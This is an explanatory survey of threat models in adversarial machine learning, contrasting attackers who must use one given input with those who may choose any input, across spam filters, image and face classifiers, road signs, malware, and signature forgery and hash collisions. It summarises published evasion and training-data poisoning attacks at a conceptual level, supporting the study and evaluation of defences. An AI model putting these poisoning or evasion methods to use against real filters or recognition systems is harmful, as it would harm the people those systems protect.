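# Fixed and attacker-chosen inputs in threat models for machine learning

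## Classifiers, attackers and where the input comes from

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Consider two spammers who face the same email filter. A client has paid the first to deliver one particular message, so the first spammer fails if the filter stops it. The second sells watches and will send any text that sells them. If the filter stops ninety-nine versions of the pitch but passes the hundredth, the second spammer has succeeded and can send that version to everybody. The second spammer therefore has many more chances to get past the filter than the first.

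The filter is a *classifier*, a program that takes an input (an email, a photograph, a piece of software) and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from a training set of inputs that already have labels. A *misclassification* is a wrong label. An *adversarial example*, in the broad sense, is any input designed to cause one. In a narrower sense that became common with image classifiers, it is a slightly altered copy of an input that the classifier got right. The original is the *starting input* (some papers call it the seed or source), and the alteration is the *perturbation*, which often has a size limit. The narrow sense requires a starting input, so a message that a spammer writes from scratch can be an adversarial example only in the broad sense.

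A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Much of the discussion of threat models concerns knowledge: a "white-box" attacker can inspect the classifier's internals, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. The two spammers may know the same things, but they differ in which inputs would count as a success. The first is a *fixed-input attacker*, who must get one given input, or an altered version of it, misclassified. The second is a *chosen-input attacker*, who may submit any input within the rules and needs only one misclassification. The rules usually include a *content constraint*, which requires that the input still serves its purpose, such as advertising a product.

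### From one message to any message

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley drew this distinction early, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). The paper deals mainly with intrusion detection systems, which label network events as normal or as intrusions, and it sorts attacks along three axes. One is influence, meaning whether the attacker can tamper with the training data or can only probe the finished classifier. Another is the kind of harm, since an attacker may want hostile inputs let through or may want so many errors that the owner gives up on the system. The third is specificity. A "targeted" attack concentrates on a particular point or a small set of points, while an "indiscriminate" attack has a looser goal, such as "any false negative", meaning any hostile input that the system labels harmless. When probing a finished system, a targeted attacker has to find a permitted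 intrusion within a small set of possibilities, while an indiscriminate attacker can look for any permitted intrusion.

They described specificity as a continuous spectrum, and the "small set" in their definition is already some way from the end. A spammer with a dozen acceptable messages falls between the first spammer and the second. Such a *pool attacker* has a finite set of possible starting inputs and may attack whichever is easiest.

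The longer version of the taxonomy, *The security of machine learning* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), uses a spam example to illustrate both targeted and indiscriminate attacks. A spammer wants to get a new message past a filter that is periodically retrained on new mail, so the spammer first sends harmless mail built from the same words. The pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two texts are identical to a filter that only counts single words, so training on the harmless one makes the filter more likely to pass the other. The attack is targeted if the spammer already has one particular message to send. It is indiscriminate if the spam is polymorphic, meaning that it has many variants and any of them would serve, because the mis-training then has to work for only one variant. Barreno and colleagues also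 warn that messages with words highly indicative of spam, such as "Viagra", may be harder to get through this way. A spammer with many variants can drop the ones that contain such words, which isn't possible with a fixed message.

That attack corrupts the training data. Barreno and colleagues also describe a "shifty spammer" who leaves training alone and disguises spam until it gets past the finished filter. Most later research studies this setting. In the targeted version, the spammer again has a particular message to deliver, while in the indiscriminate version the spammer works on several campaigns at once to find out which modifications evade the filter. However, heavy probing may look anomalous and expose the spammer, and a heavily disguised message may sell less.

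Either kind of attacker can use the same technique. When the group classified published attacks, it put "good word" attacks, in which a spammer pads spam with words typical of legitimate mail, under both headings. The spammer may want to get one particular message past the filter or any message, and padding works for both.

In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues argued that targeted attacks are more sensitive than indiscriminate ones to small shifts in the decision boundary, the line between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects, because a shift is more likely to change the answer on the few points that matter to the attacker. They therefore suggested adding some randomness to where the boundary falls as a defence against targeted tampering with training data, though they called their thoughts on defences speculative. The defence is limited because a shift that blocks one intrusion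 may let another through, and an indiscriminate attacker would accept either.

On the Berkeley axis, however, "indiscriminate" covers both attackers for whom any one success will do and attackers who want as many as possible, and only the first kind are chosen-input attackers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes two attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes that are meant to get legitimate mail blocked. In the "focused" attack, the attacker knows part of one legitimate email and sends spam containing its words, so that the filter learns to reject that email. In the "dictionary" attack, the attacker sends spam containing a very long word list, 90,000 words in one version, and the retrained filter starts rejecting legitimate mail in general. The paper classes the dictionary attack as indiscriminate, but a dictionary attacker gains almost nothing from one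 blocked email and needs a great many, whereas the watch seller needs only one success.

### How the attacker came to receive a random image

In the decade after 2013, most research attention went to image classifiers and had little to do with burglars or spammers, and the attacker's freedom to choose the input dropped out of the usual set-up. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the shift to 2013, when groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples. The attacker calculates how each small change to an input would move the classifier's output, then makes the changes that push it towards an error. Szegedy's group took a photograph that a neural network labelled correctly, altered the pixels so slightly that a person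 would typically see no difference, and got a different label. The result was surprising because the two pictures were so similar, so any description of the attack had to include the original.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines how the set-up became a rule. Part of the reason was convenience. Researchers need the right answers to score a classifier on strange inputs, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had found an easy way to get them by staying close to inputs whose labels are already known. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a small enough change, so it keeps its label and no person has to check it. A test set, the batch of labelled inputs that researchers hold back from training to check a classifier, supplies many pictures to alter in this way.

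The procedure is then easy to write down. Take a test image x with true label y, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage within a size limit ε:

δ* = the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

The evaluation reports how often the classifier f is wrong on the result, on average over random draws of x and y:

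error under attack = E[ 1 if f(x + δ*) ≠ y, otherwise 0 ]

One minus this figure is the *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest permitted perturbation found. The attacker controls only δ, and the image x is drawn at random.

Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant this as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped a solution would carry over to harder ones. Well over fifty papers on defences then adopted the same rules, and many of them made claims about security. The older work on spam and malware had little influence on these papers. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) surveyed the two lines of research together and reported connections between them, along with common misconceptions about how to evaluate security.

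### Five answers to one question

Gilmer and colleagues asked of attacks that perturb an input, "where did this initial example come from?" They credited Barreno's group with distinguishing fixed from attacker-chosen inputs in spam, and extended the distinction into five sets of rules for the attacker.

| Category | What the attacker may submit | Does the attacker choose the starting input? | Example |
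|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody could detect | No | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | No | Pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | Yes | Innocent-sounding audio that gives orders to a voice assistant |
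| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Yes | Email spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Yes | Unlocking a stolen phone |

"Yes" in the table includes attackers who use no starting input. For example, some spammers put their advertisement in an image they draw from scratch to get past the filter, so there is no original to compare it with. A person in disguise has a real face, but it matters as a starting input only if the defender saw it before the disguise.

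The boundary between fixed and chosen inputs falls between content-preserving and content-constrained attacks. A content-preserving attacker must submit a picture of a particular cat, while a content-constrained attacker can submit a picture of any cat. Gilmer and colleagues give an example of each, both aimed at a social network's filter for prohibited images. One attacker wants to harass a particular person with compromising pictures, which must clearly show that person. The other is a troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto the site. The filter may be the same in both cases, but the troll can start from any illicit image, and Gilmer and colleagues say that an evaluation of a defence against the troll should take this into account.

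Their definitions of the first two categories don't distinguish between two ways an attacker can lack a choice of input. In the formal definitions, the attacker receives a random draw from the data. The boxing pirate has to use a particular match because it is the one people want to watch. Neither attacker can swap the input for an easier one, so both are fixed-input attackers. But an average over random inputs predicts the pirate's chances only if this match is about as hard to disguise as a typical input, which is not guaranteed.

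An attacker who is given a fixed input can still be strong. Gilmer and colleagues tested the then-leading defence for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack could change the background pixels by any amount but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, so people could still read the number. Robust accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which used no knowledge of the classifier's internals, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. In both attacks the starting image was given. They differed from the attacks the defence was built for only in the size and kind of perturbation allowed, which is a separate matter from who picks the input.

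The paper's main complaint was about the empty cell in the table. In 2018, the group looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change to a given input, and could not find a compelling example. Attackers may well prefer to be subtle, but one who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different input. Goodfellow, a co-author, partly defended the small-perturbation work as basic research that may later bear on security. That seems a fair reason to study the problem, but it doesn't justify treating the resulting scores as a measure of safety against an attacker who can choose the input.

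### Two meanings of "targeted"

"Targeted" no longer usually means what it did in Barreno's vocabulary. In most current work on altered inputs, a "targeted" attack must produce a particular wrong label, while an "untargeted" attack can produce any wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues use the words this way. The clash did not trouble the Berkeley group, probably because the group analysed only classifiers with two labels. A spam filter can misclassify spam only as legitimate mail, so the attacker has no choice of wrong label. With an image classifier that has a thousand labels, the attacker can choose among 999 wrong labels for a picture of a cat.

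The two meanings of "targeted" are independent. An attacker may be limited to one particular photograph of a cat or free to use any photograph of any cat. In either case, the attacker may need the label "dog" or may accept any label other than "cat". These choices give four different attackers. Depending on who uses the term, calling one of them "targeted" means either that the attacker needs a particular label or that the attacker must use a particular photograph. *Specific-error attack* is a safer name for an attack that must produce one particular wrong label.

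The NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, doesn't resolve the ambiguity in "targeted". In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues call an attack on a trained classifier targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong class it outputs. For attacks that tamper with training data, they use "targeted poisoning" in Barreno's sense, to mean changing the prediction on a small number of particular samples. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, which focuses on agentic systems (AI that takes actions as well as giving answers). NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December, and the 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

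In its glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample" that induces misclassification or misbehaviour. This wording implies, perhaps unintentionally, that the attacker starts from an existing input. Read literally, it covers a spammer who alters a given message but not one who writes a new message from scratch.

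## Four attacks, from one given input to a free choice

The spammer with one paid message and the watch seller who will write anything differ in which inputs they may submit. To state the difference exactly, let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an input x, and let c(x) be the true label. The classifier makes an error on x if f(x) ≠ c(x). For a starting input x, let the permitted set S(x) contain every version of x that the attacker may submit. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines a threat model for images as a function that takes an image and returns its valid perturbations. S(x) might contain every image whose pixel values lie within 8/255 of those of x, every rotation of x by up to 7.5 degrees, or every image the attacker can make by rotating x and then adding noise.

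The four games below differ only in where the attacker begins.

| Game | The attacker begins with | The attacker wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Given input | One input, x₀ | Some x′ in S(x₀) has f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
| Random draw | One input x, which comes at random from the data | Some x′ in S(x) has f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
| Pool | A list of inputs, x₁ to xₙ | For at least one xᵢ, some x′ in S(xᵢ) has f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
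| Free choice | A set A of allowed inputs | Some x′ in A has f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

The spammer with the paid message plays the given-input game. Here x₀ is the client's text, S(x₀) holds every rewording that the client would accept, and the result is a plain yes or no. In the random-draw game the attacker has no more choice than that, but chance picks the input, so the result is a probability:

risk = Pr[ some x′ in S(x) has f(x′) ≠ c(x′) ], where x comes at random from the data

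*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives this formula with S(x) as the set of all inputs within distance r of x. Robust accuracy is one minus the risk, provided that the attack used in the evaluation finds every error. If the attack misses some, the classifier looks more robust than it is.

In the usual threat model, the attacker still makes a limited change to an input they did not choose. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) describes as "established" the threat model in which the attacker can only add a perturbation of limited size to x. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long theoretical treatment of deep learning, the attacker likewise searches locally around a test input.

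A watch seller who writes a pitch from scratch, instead of picking from a dozen acceptable ones, is playing the free-choice game rather than the pool game. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with free choice. The defender's classifier has to tell birds from bicycles and may abstain from answering. The set A holds every picture that all the human judges agree is unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. Attackers can inspect the whole classifier and submit any picture in A, and a single confident mistake breaks the defence. A classifier that always abstained would never make one, so the rules also require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The contest needs human judges because an attacker's picture may have no original from which the organisers could copy the label.

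The table compares the classifier's answer on x′ with the true label of x′, c(x′). Diochnos and colleagues found that some papers instead compare it with the classifier's answer on x, and others with the true label of x. If an attacker redraws a 3 until it is plainly an 8, and the classifier answers "8", both of those tests count a successful attack even though the classifier is right. The answer has changed, and it no longer matches the label of the original. All three definitions agree if the classifier got x right and every input in S(x) has the same true label as x. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the comparison with c(x′), which is the only one that always works in the free-choice game, since there may be no x.

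### When a win in one game carries over

Suppose that x₀ is one of the inputs in the pool, and that A contains everything the pool attacker may submit. Then each set lies inside the next:

S(x₀) ⊆ S(x₁) ∪ … ∪ S(xₙ) ⊆ A

An x′ that wins the given-input game belongs to all of these sets, so it also wins the pool game and the free-choice game. The random-draw game is slightly different because its result is a probability. If the risk is above zero, some possible draw leads to a winning x′, and a free-choice attacker can submit that x′ if A contains it.

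The reverse does not hold, because a free-choice attacker may win with an error far from S(x₀). A classifier with no errors in A is therefore safe from all four attackers, but a proof that S(x₀) contains no errors protects only x₀.

If an attacker can disguise only one of ten photographs well enough to fool a filter, the risk over a random draw is 10%, so robust accuracy is 90%. That figure is correct as an average, but it gives the wrong odds for an attacker who must use one of the other nine and never succeeds, and for one who can choose from all ten and always succeeds.

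Diochnos and colleagues proved a result that shows the difference between the games on a larger scale. Their inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the classifier is wrong on 1% of them. A free-choice attacker who can recognise an error needs no perturbation, because one string in a hundred is already misclassified. An attacker who receives a random string has to flip some bits. For strings of 10,000 bits, about 117 flips are enough to reach an error from at least half of all strings, and about 234 are enough for 99% of them, whatever the classifier. An attacker given a string from the remaining 1% might need more. Photographs are not random bits, and Diochnos and colleagues say that results of this kind do not yet cover images or voices.

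They also stress that the formula covers only whether a winning x′ exists, and an attacker may be unable to find it. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, therefore defined the random-draw game as cryptographers do, with a challenger and an attacker. The challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh test input and gives it to the attacker with its label. The attacker may query the classifier and must return an input that differs from the original in at most b places. The attacker wins if the classifier mislabels the returned input without abstaining, so returning the original unaltered wins if the classifier already mislabels it. The classifier counts as robust if no attacker with realistic computing power can win at more than a stated rate plus a negligible margin.

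Garg and colleagues then built an artificial task in which errors lie close to many inputs but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no realistic attacker can find them. Each input includes a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The input also contains the public key, encoded with enough redundancy that b changes cannot turn it into a different key. The classifier abstains if the signature is invalid. An attacker who alters the content therefore needs a new signature, which they cannot make without the secret key.

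This protection disappears in the free-choice game. The attacker can create a new pair of keys, take any content that the underlying classifier gets wrong, sign it and submit it. Because the signature is valid, the classifier gives its wrong answer. The same classifier can therefore be about as safe as its ordinary error rate allows in the random-draw game, yet easy to fool in the free-choice game.

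The implications also depend on the rules being the same in each game. A badly smudged picture of a bird might be a permitted version of x₀, but if one judge in the bird-or-bicycle contest found it ambiguous, it would not be in A, and a win with it would not carry over. The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker with a thousand possible inputs and only three tries may choose three that fail.

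If the rules do match, the attacker with more options should never do worse, because "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one", as Gilmer and colleagues write. When a paper reports that a classifier is more robust against the stronger attacker, they call the result hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete, perhaps because the attack program got stuck. Their examples concern the attacker's knowledge and choice of wrong label, but the same check applies to the choice of input. If an attacker with a pool of inputs does worse in a test than an attacker with one input from that pool, and both had enough attempts, then the pool attacker's search was poor.

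In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed inputs and hopes for a mistake. If the input is drawn at random, the attack's success rate equals the classifier's error rate on such inputs. An attacker with many test images can keep submitting them until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues found that many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary data, which makes this attack easier.

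### Which game a system faces

To place a real system on the range from one given input to a free choice, it helps to ask who supplies the input, which of its properties the attack must preserve, and how many other inputs would serve the attacker equally well.

| Attack | Who supplies the input | What must survive | Equally good substitutes | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign at one junction | Road authority | Nothing | None | Given input |
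| Any stop sign | Road authority | Nothing | Every other stop sign | Pool |
| Passing for one named person | Attacker, with their own face | A face that looks real, if guards are watching | None | Given input |
| Any one of a banned group past a camera | The group | A face that looks real, if guards are watching | The other members | Pool |
| One compromising photograph | Attacker | The person's identity and what the picture shows | None | Given input |
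| Any prohibited image | Attacker | Some prohibited content | Practically unlimited | Free choice |
| Malware | Its author | What the program does | Every program that does the same | Free choice |
| Blocking somebody else's email | The sender | Everything, since the attacker cannot edit it | None | Given input |

Someone can supply an input without having a choice of inputs. The person who uploads a compromising photograph and the troll who uploads a prohibited image both supply the input, but only the troll can switch to a different picture if the filter stops the first one.

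Stop signs are the most common example in the literature on perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can start with any stop sign from one who wants an accident at a specific junction. They also note that sign detectors make mistakes on unaltered signs. An attacker who doesn't mind where the accident happens could therefore look for a sign that detectors already misclassify, without altering it. The attacker who wants an accident at a specific junction has to tamper with the sign there unless detectors already misclassify it.

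*Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who want cars to brake suddenly so that the vehicles behind run into them. The attackers can start with any speed-limit sign or any sign that ends a limit. The attack works if a car reads the altered sign as an order to stop at once (a stop, no-entry or no-vehicles sign), or as a speed limit of no more than half the real one. The choice of sign also affects which errors are useful. In the paper's data, there are seven useful misreadings for a 120 km/h sign and three for a 20 km/h sign.

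They wrote this as a game in which the attacker receives a set of inputs and a list of the misclassifications that would count as a win. In principle the set can hold many signs or many faces, which makes it a pool. But when they tested classifiers on road signs, they gave the attack one randomly drawn speed sign at a time, as most researchers do. They therefore measured a random-draw score with a longer list of acceptable wrong labels, and did not measure how well an attacker who could pick the sign would do.

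Even so, the new score was at most weakly correlated with the old ones. For each of six network designs and two limits on the perturbation, Lin and colleagues trained 100 classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. They compared the new score with ordinary accuracy, robustness to attacks that seek any error, and robustness to attacks that seek a specific error. The correlations all lay between −0.4 and 0.4. Robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which of two such classifiers better resists the braking attack.

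With faces, it is easy to confuse a choice of starting input with a choice of wrong label. An intruder who has to pass for somebody on an access list has only one face to start from, but succeeds if mistaken for anyone on the list. A banned group that wants to get any one member past a camera can choose which face to send. Gilmer and colleagues imagine such a group facing guards who do not know the banned faces but watch for suspicious behaviour, so a disguise has to look like a real and mostly uncovered face. In another example from Lin and colleagues, students who want to open the grade book have both choices, because any student may try and may pass for any teacher.

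An attacker's success can depend heavily on which labels count as acceptable. *FACESEC* (2021) tested systems that recognise 100 people and found that attackers had much more difficulty passing for one assigned person than avoiding recognition as themselves. When attackers lacked accurate knowledge of the system, attacks that a person could carry out physically had success rates as low as 0% at passing for the assigned person. In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022), an experiment with only three attackers, success depended on how much the attacker resembled the victim. Attackers did better when the enrolled faces matched their race and gender, and when more faces were enrolled, as one would expect if a longer list is more likely to include someone who looks like the attacker.

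In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), Nguyen, Arora and colleagues ran live tests with one fixed target and with several. A projector cast a computed pattern of light on the attacker's face while a camera recorded it for about 30 seconds. Twenty-five people tried to pass for the actor Rowan Atkinson. Twenty-three fooled FaceNet and 21 fooled SphereFace, both open-source systems, and 15 fooled a commercial system whose internals the team could not inspect. Ten people then each tried to pass for the five people in a database whom they most resembled. On FaceNet, 44 of the 50 attempts succeeded.

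That is 88%, slightly below the 92% for Atkinson. Both figures are rates per attempt, which are the wrong measure for an attacker who can choose among victims and needs only one success. Only six of the 50 attempts failed, so at most one of the ten people can have failed all five times, and at least nine could pass for somebody. The comparison with Atkinson is rough, because the samples are small and the groups of people were different.

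The scoring rule in these tests also affects what "one given face" means. Nguyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any image from the recording matched the target, so an attacker who moves a little in front of the camera supplies many inputs, only one of which has to match. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) instead requires a single barely visible perturbation to work on every photograph of the attacker in a set. The success rate was 2.28% with two photographs and 0.6% with three. The scoring rule alone does not account for the gap between those rates and Nguyen's 92%, since light from a projector is far more visible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models for similar reasons. Still, a camera system that accepts any one matching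 frame gives an intruder with only one face a small pool of inputs, and requiring every frame to match removes that advantage.

For malware, the given-input and free-choice games can be the same. Suppose x₀ is a program that steals passwords. If S(x₀) contains every program that steals passwords equally well, then S(x₀) and A are identical, and an attacker who "must use x₀" has the same options as one with a free choice. An attacker who bought a finished program and cannot rewrite it has a much smaller permitted set.

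Gilmer and colleagues place malware authors near the free-choice end of the range, because they control the whole program and need only keep it working. Some already write polymorphic viruses, which encrypt their harmful part and vary the routine that decrypts it. Yet at least two papers on defending malware detectors had assumed that the attacker changes only a few of the features the detector measures. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that a malware author would start from a randomly drawn malicious program, let alone change so little of it.

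### Choice of input and size of change

A fixed-input attacker may still be able to make large and obvious changes. An attacker who wants to cause an accident at one junction can't choose a different sign, but can put a bag over the sign there or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a fallen sign fools the classifier every time, in any light and from any angle, and that knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning.

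The same was true of their MNIST tests, in which altered backgrounds cut robust accuracy to 0% and random lines needed a median of six tries. They meant these tests to stand in for the compromising photograph, with the digit replacing the person who has to stay recognisable. The background attack therefore didn't change any pixel brighter than 0.7 or within two steps of one.

Training the classifier against a larger pixel limit would not have helped. Gilmer and colleagues note that the altered images lay so far from the originals that a limit large enough to include them would also have included images of other digits. A classifier can't give the same answer for every image within that distance and still read digits correctly. For an attack like this, the permitted set therefore has to be defined by what the altered image must preserve rather than by distance. *From Approximation to Emergence*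 makes the general point that a distance limit of this kind "is a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

The kind of change matters as well as its size. Jordan and colleagues trained image classifiers against added noise and spatial changes, which move pixels around. Each classifier resisted only the kinds of change it was trained against. Attacks that combined noise with spatial changes caused far more errors than either alone, although the altered images looked no more different from the originals. The starting image was fixed in all of these attacks.

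Conversely, the pool can be large and S(x) tiny. An attacker might have ten thousand photographs to choose from but be able to make only invisible changes to each one, for instance because somebody will compare it with the original.

Papers use the word "unrestricted" both for attacks that need a given input and for attacks that don't. *SCOOTER* (2025), a method for getting people to judge altered images, defines an unrestricted adversarial example as a modified version of a given image x that keeps the original's meaning and doesn't look modified, with no numerical limit on the change. The attacker still needs x. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) uses the same word for inputs that need not come from any natural input. By the *SCOOTER* definition, the harasser's doctored photograph may qualify, but a picture that a troll made from nothing does not. A claim that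 a defence resists "unrestricted" attacks could therefore refer to either attacker.

The two questions do meet at one extreme. Jordan and colleagues observe that, with no constraint on the perturbation, an attacker could replace a given image with any other. S(x₀) would then contain every image, and the given-input game would in effect become a free choice. Being stuck with x₀ means that the attacker has to keep some part of x₀ or carry out the attack in one particular place.

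### Harder attacks that do more harm

An attack on one given input is at least as hard as an attack on any input the attacker chooses from a set that includes it, but it isn't necessarily less dangerous. Barreno and colleagues account for this with a cost function C(x, f(x), y), which measures the harm done when the classifier gives the label f(x) to an input x whose true label is y. The total harm is the sum of C over all the inputs that arrive. An attack on a particular input concentrates the harm in one or a few terms of that sum, while an indiscriminate attack spreads it over many.

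Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in twenty gets a particular compromising photograph past a filter, and that each success does 1,000 units of harm to the person in it. Suppose also that a troll always gets some objectionable picture through, and that it does 10 units of harm before a moderator removes it. The expected harm per attempt is 50 for the photograph and 10 for the troll's picture. A site that looked only at how often attacks succeed would focus on the troll, despite the lower expected harm.

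An email that the attacker wants blocked but can't choose or edit is an extreme case of a given input. Barreno and colleagues imagine a business owner who wants a competitor's orders to end up in the competitor's spam folder. Customers write those emails, so S(x₀) contains only x₀. If the filter already labels x₀ correctly, the attacker can succeed only by changing the filter.

The focused attack on SpamBayes does this with spam that contains words from the target email. Barreno and colleagues tried it on 35 target emails, with attack messages making up 1% of a training set of about 1,000 messages. SpamBayes labels mail as legitimate, spam or unsure. When the attacker guessed a tenth of the words correctly, the filter labelled 78% of the target emails legitimate and was unsure about the rest. When the attacker guessed half the words, it labelled 5.8% legitimate and 23% spam. When the attacker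 guessed all of them, it labelled none legitimate and 86% spam.

They also tested a defence that checks each new training message and discards it if training on it makes the filter noticeably less accurate on a sample of known mail. This caught every message in the dictionary attack, which targets legitimate mail in general, but did much worse at protecting a single email. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, which made the attack messages easiest to spot, the defence discarded only a quarter of them, and 66% of the target emails still went to spam. Barreno and colleagues say this is probably because the known mail may contain nothing much like the email under attack, so the filter can seem to work normally while it blocks that email.

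## The same difference in cryptography

In the 1980s, cryptographers had to decide whether an attacker who produces a useless forgery has broken a digital signature scheme. A forgery is a valid signature on a message that the owner of the secret key never signed. Garg and colleagues later built digital signatures into their classifier.

### Forging one message or any message

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people called signature schemes "secure" without specifying the attack. They listed four ways to break a scheme, from most to least severe.

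| Break | What the attacker achieves |
|---|---|
| Total break | Computes the secret key |
| Universal forgery | Finds an efficient way to sign any message |
| Selective forgery | Signs one particular message, fixed in advance |
| Existential forgery | Signs at least one message, whatever it is |

A selective forger is a fixed-input attacker because it must forge a signature on a particular message, such as an order to pay Eve $1,000. An existential forger succeeds by forging a signature on any message that hasn't already been signed. In the 1988 definition, this forger has no control over which message gets signed. The message may be nonsense, so Goldwasser and colleagues thought such a forgery might be only "a minor nuisance". Later definitions let the forger choose the message, which makes it a chosen-input attacker.

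Forging a signature on a given message can be much harder than forging one on any message at all. In Diffie and Hellman's original proposal for digital signatures, the public key is a function f that anyone can compute but only the key's owner can reverse. The signature on a message M is the value s for which f(s) = M, so an attacker would have to reverse f to forge a signature on a given M. If any message will do, the attacker can pick s at random and use f(s) as the message. The signature is valid, though the message is almost certainly gibberish.

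Goldwasser and colleagues note that the usual remedy is to make genuine messages rare, for example by requiring each to contain a long checksum. A random string passes a 64-bit checksum about once in 2^64 attempts. This content constraint removes most of what the forger gained from being free to choose.

The phrase "chosen-message attack" refers to a different choice. In this attack, the attacker can get the owner to sign messages the attacker picks, before trying to forge a signature on some other message. These signatures can help even a selective forger. In the basic form of RSA, a widely used scheme, the signature on a product of two numbers is the product of their signatures. An attacker who wants a signature on M can therefore split M into two factors, get the owner to sign each as an innocent-looking message, and multiply the two signatures.

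Goldwasser and colleagues designed their own scheme for the hardest combination. The attacker may request signatures on any messages, choosing each after seeing the earlier signatures, and still must not be able to forge a signature on even one other message. They proved that anyone who could forge one efficiently could also factor large numbers, a problem they assumed to be hard. Their security requirement became the accepted standard for signatures.

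*Message Authentication*, a set of lecture slides, gives two reasons to prevent forgery of even meaningless messages in message authentication codes, which resemble signatures except that the sender and receiver share one secret key. Designers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose scheme, so it is dangerous to rely on assumptions about which messages matter. Some valuable messages also look random, such as cryptographic keys, program files and sensor readings. A scheme that resists existential forgery also resists the other three breaks, because each of them would let the attacker sign at least one new message.

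### Matching a given hash or finding any match

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, its hash. Signature software normally signs a document's hash instead of the whole document, so a signature on one document is also valid for any other document with the same hash. An attacker who is given a document x and finds a different one with the same hash has found a *second preimage*. An attacker who finds any two different documents with the same hash has found a *collision*. A hash function is second-preimage resistant or collision resistant if the corresponding search is infeasible.

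Suppose that a hash has n bits and each new document gets one of the 2^n possible hashes at random. A new document then has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching x, so an attacker needs about 2^n tries. An attacker who wants any matching pair can compare each new document with all the earlier ones. After q documents there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of matching, so the expected number of matches reaches one when q is about 1.4 × 2^(n/2). The average number of tries before the first match is slightly lower, about 1.25 × 2^(n/2) (Stevens, *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks*).

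The same arithmetic applies to birthdays. For an even chance that somebody shares your birthday, you need 253 other people, because 1 − (364/365)^253 is just over 0.5. For an even chance that any two people in a room share a birthday, 23 people are enough, because they form 23 × 22/2 = 253 pairs, which is the same number of comparisons.

For a 128-bit hash, a computer that tries a billion documents a second would need roughly 600 years to find a collision and 10^22 years to match a given document. A pool attacker, who needs to match only one of a million given documents, would need about a millionth of that second time, which is still 10^16 years. To make collisions as hard to find as second preimages are now, the designer would have to double the hash's length.

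### Twenty years of collisions in MD5

These figures are for attackers who simply try inputs. Cryptographers have found much faster ways to produce collisions in MD5, a 128-bit hash function that the software industry used for decades, and in its 160-bit successor SHA-1. Stevens's survey gives the figures below, measured in evaluations of the hash function.

| Attack | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
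| Any collision, by trial | 2^64 | 2^80 |
| Collision with a shared beginning | 2^40 in 2004, 2^16 by 2009 | 2^63.1 for the first actual pair, in 2017 |
| Collision with two chosen beginnings | 2^49 in 2007, 2^39 by 2009 | 2^63.4 in 2020 |

The first MD5 collisions were between pairs of files that differed only in 128 bytes of random-looking data. By 2006 researchers had used such pairs to make digital certificates with different keys, and Word and PDF files that looked different to a reader, although the collisions had at first seemed not very harmful because an attacker had little control over the difference. The attack with two chosen beginnings gave attackers more control. They could start one file as an innocent certificate and the other as a malicious one, then compute endings that gave both the same hash.

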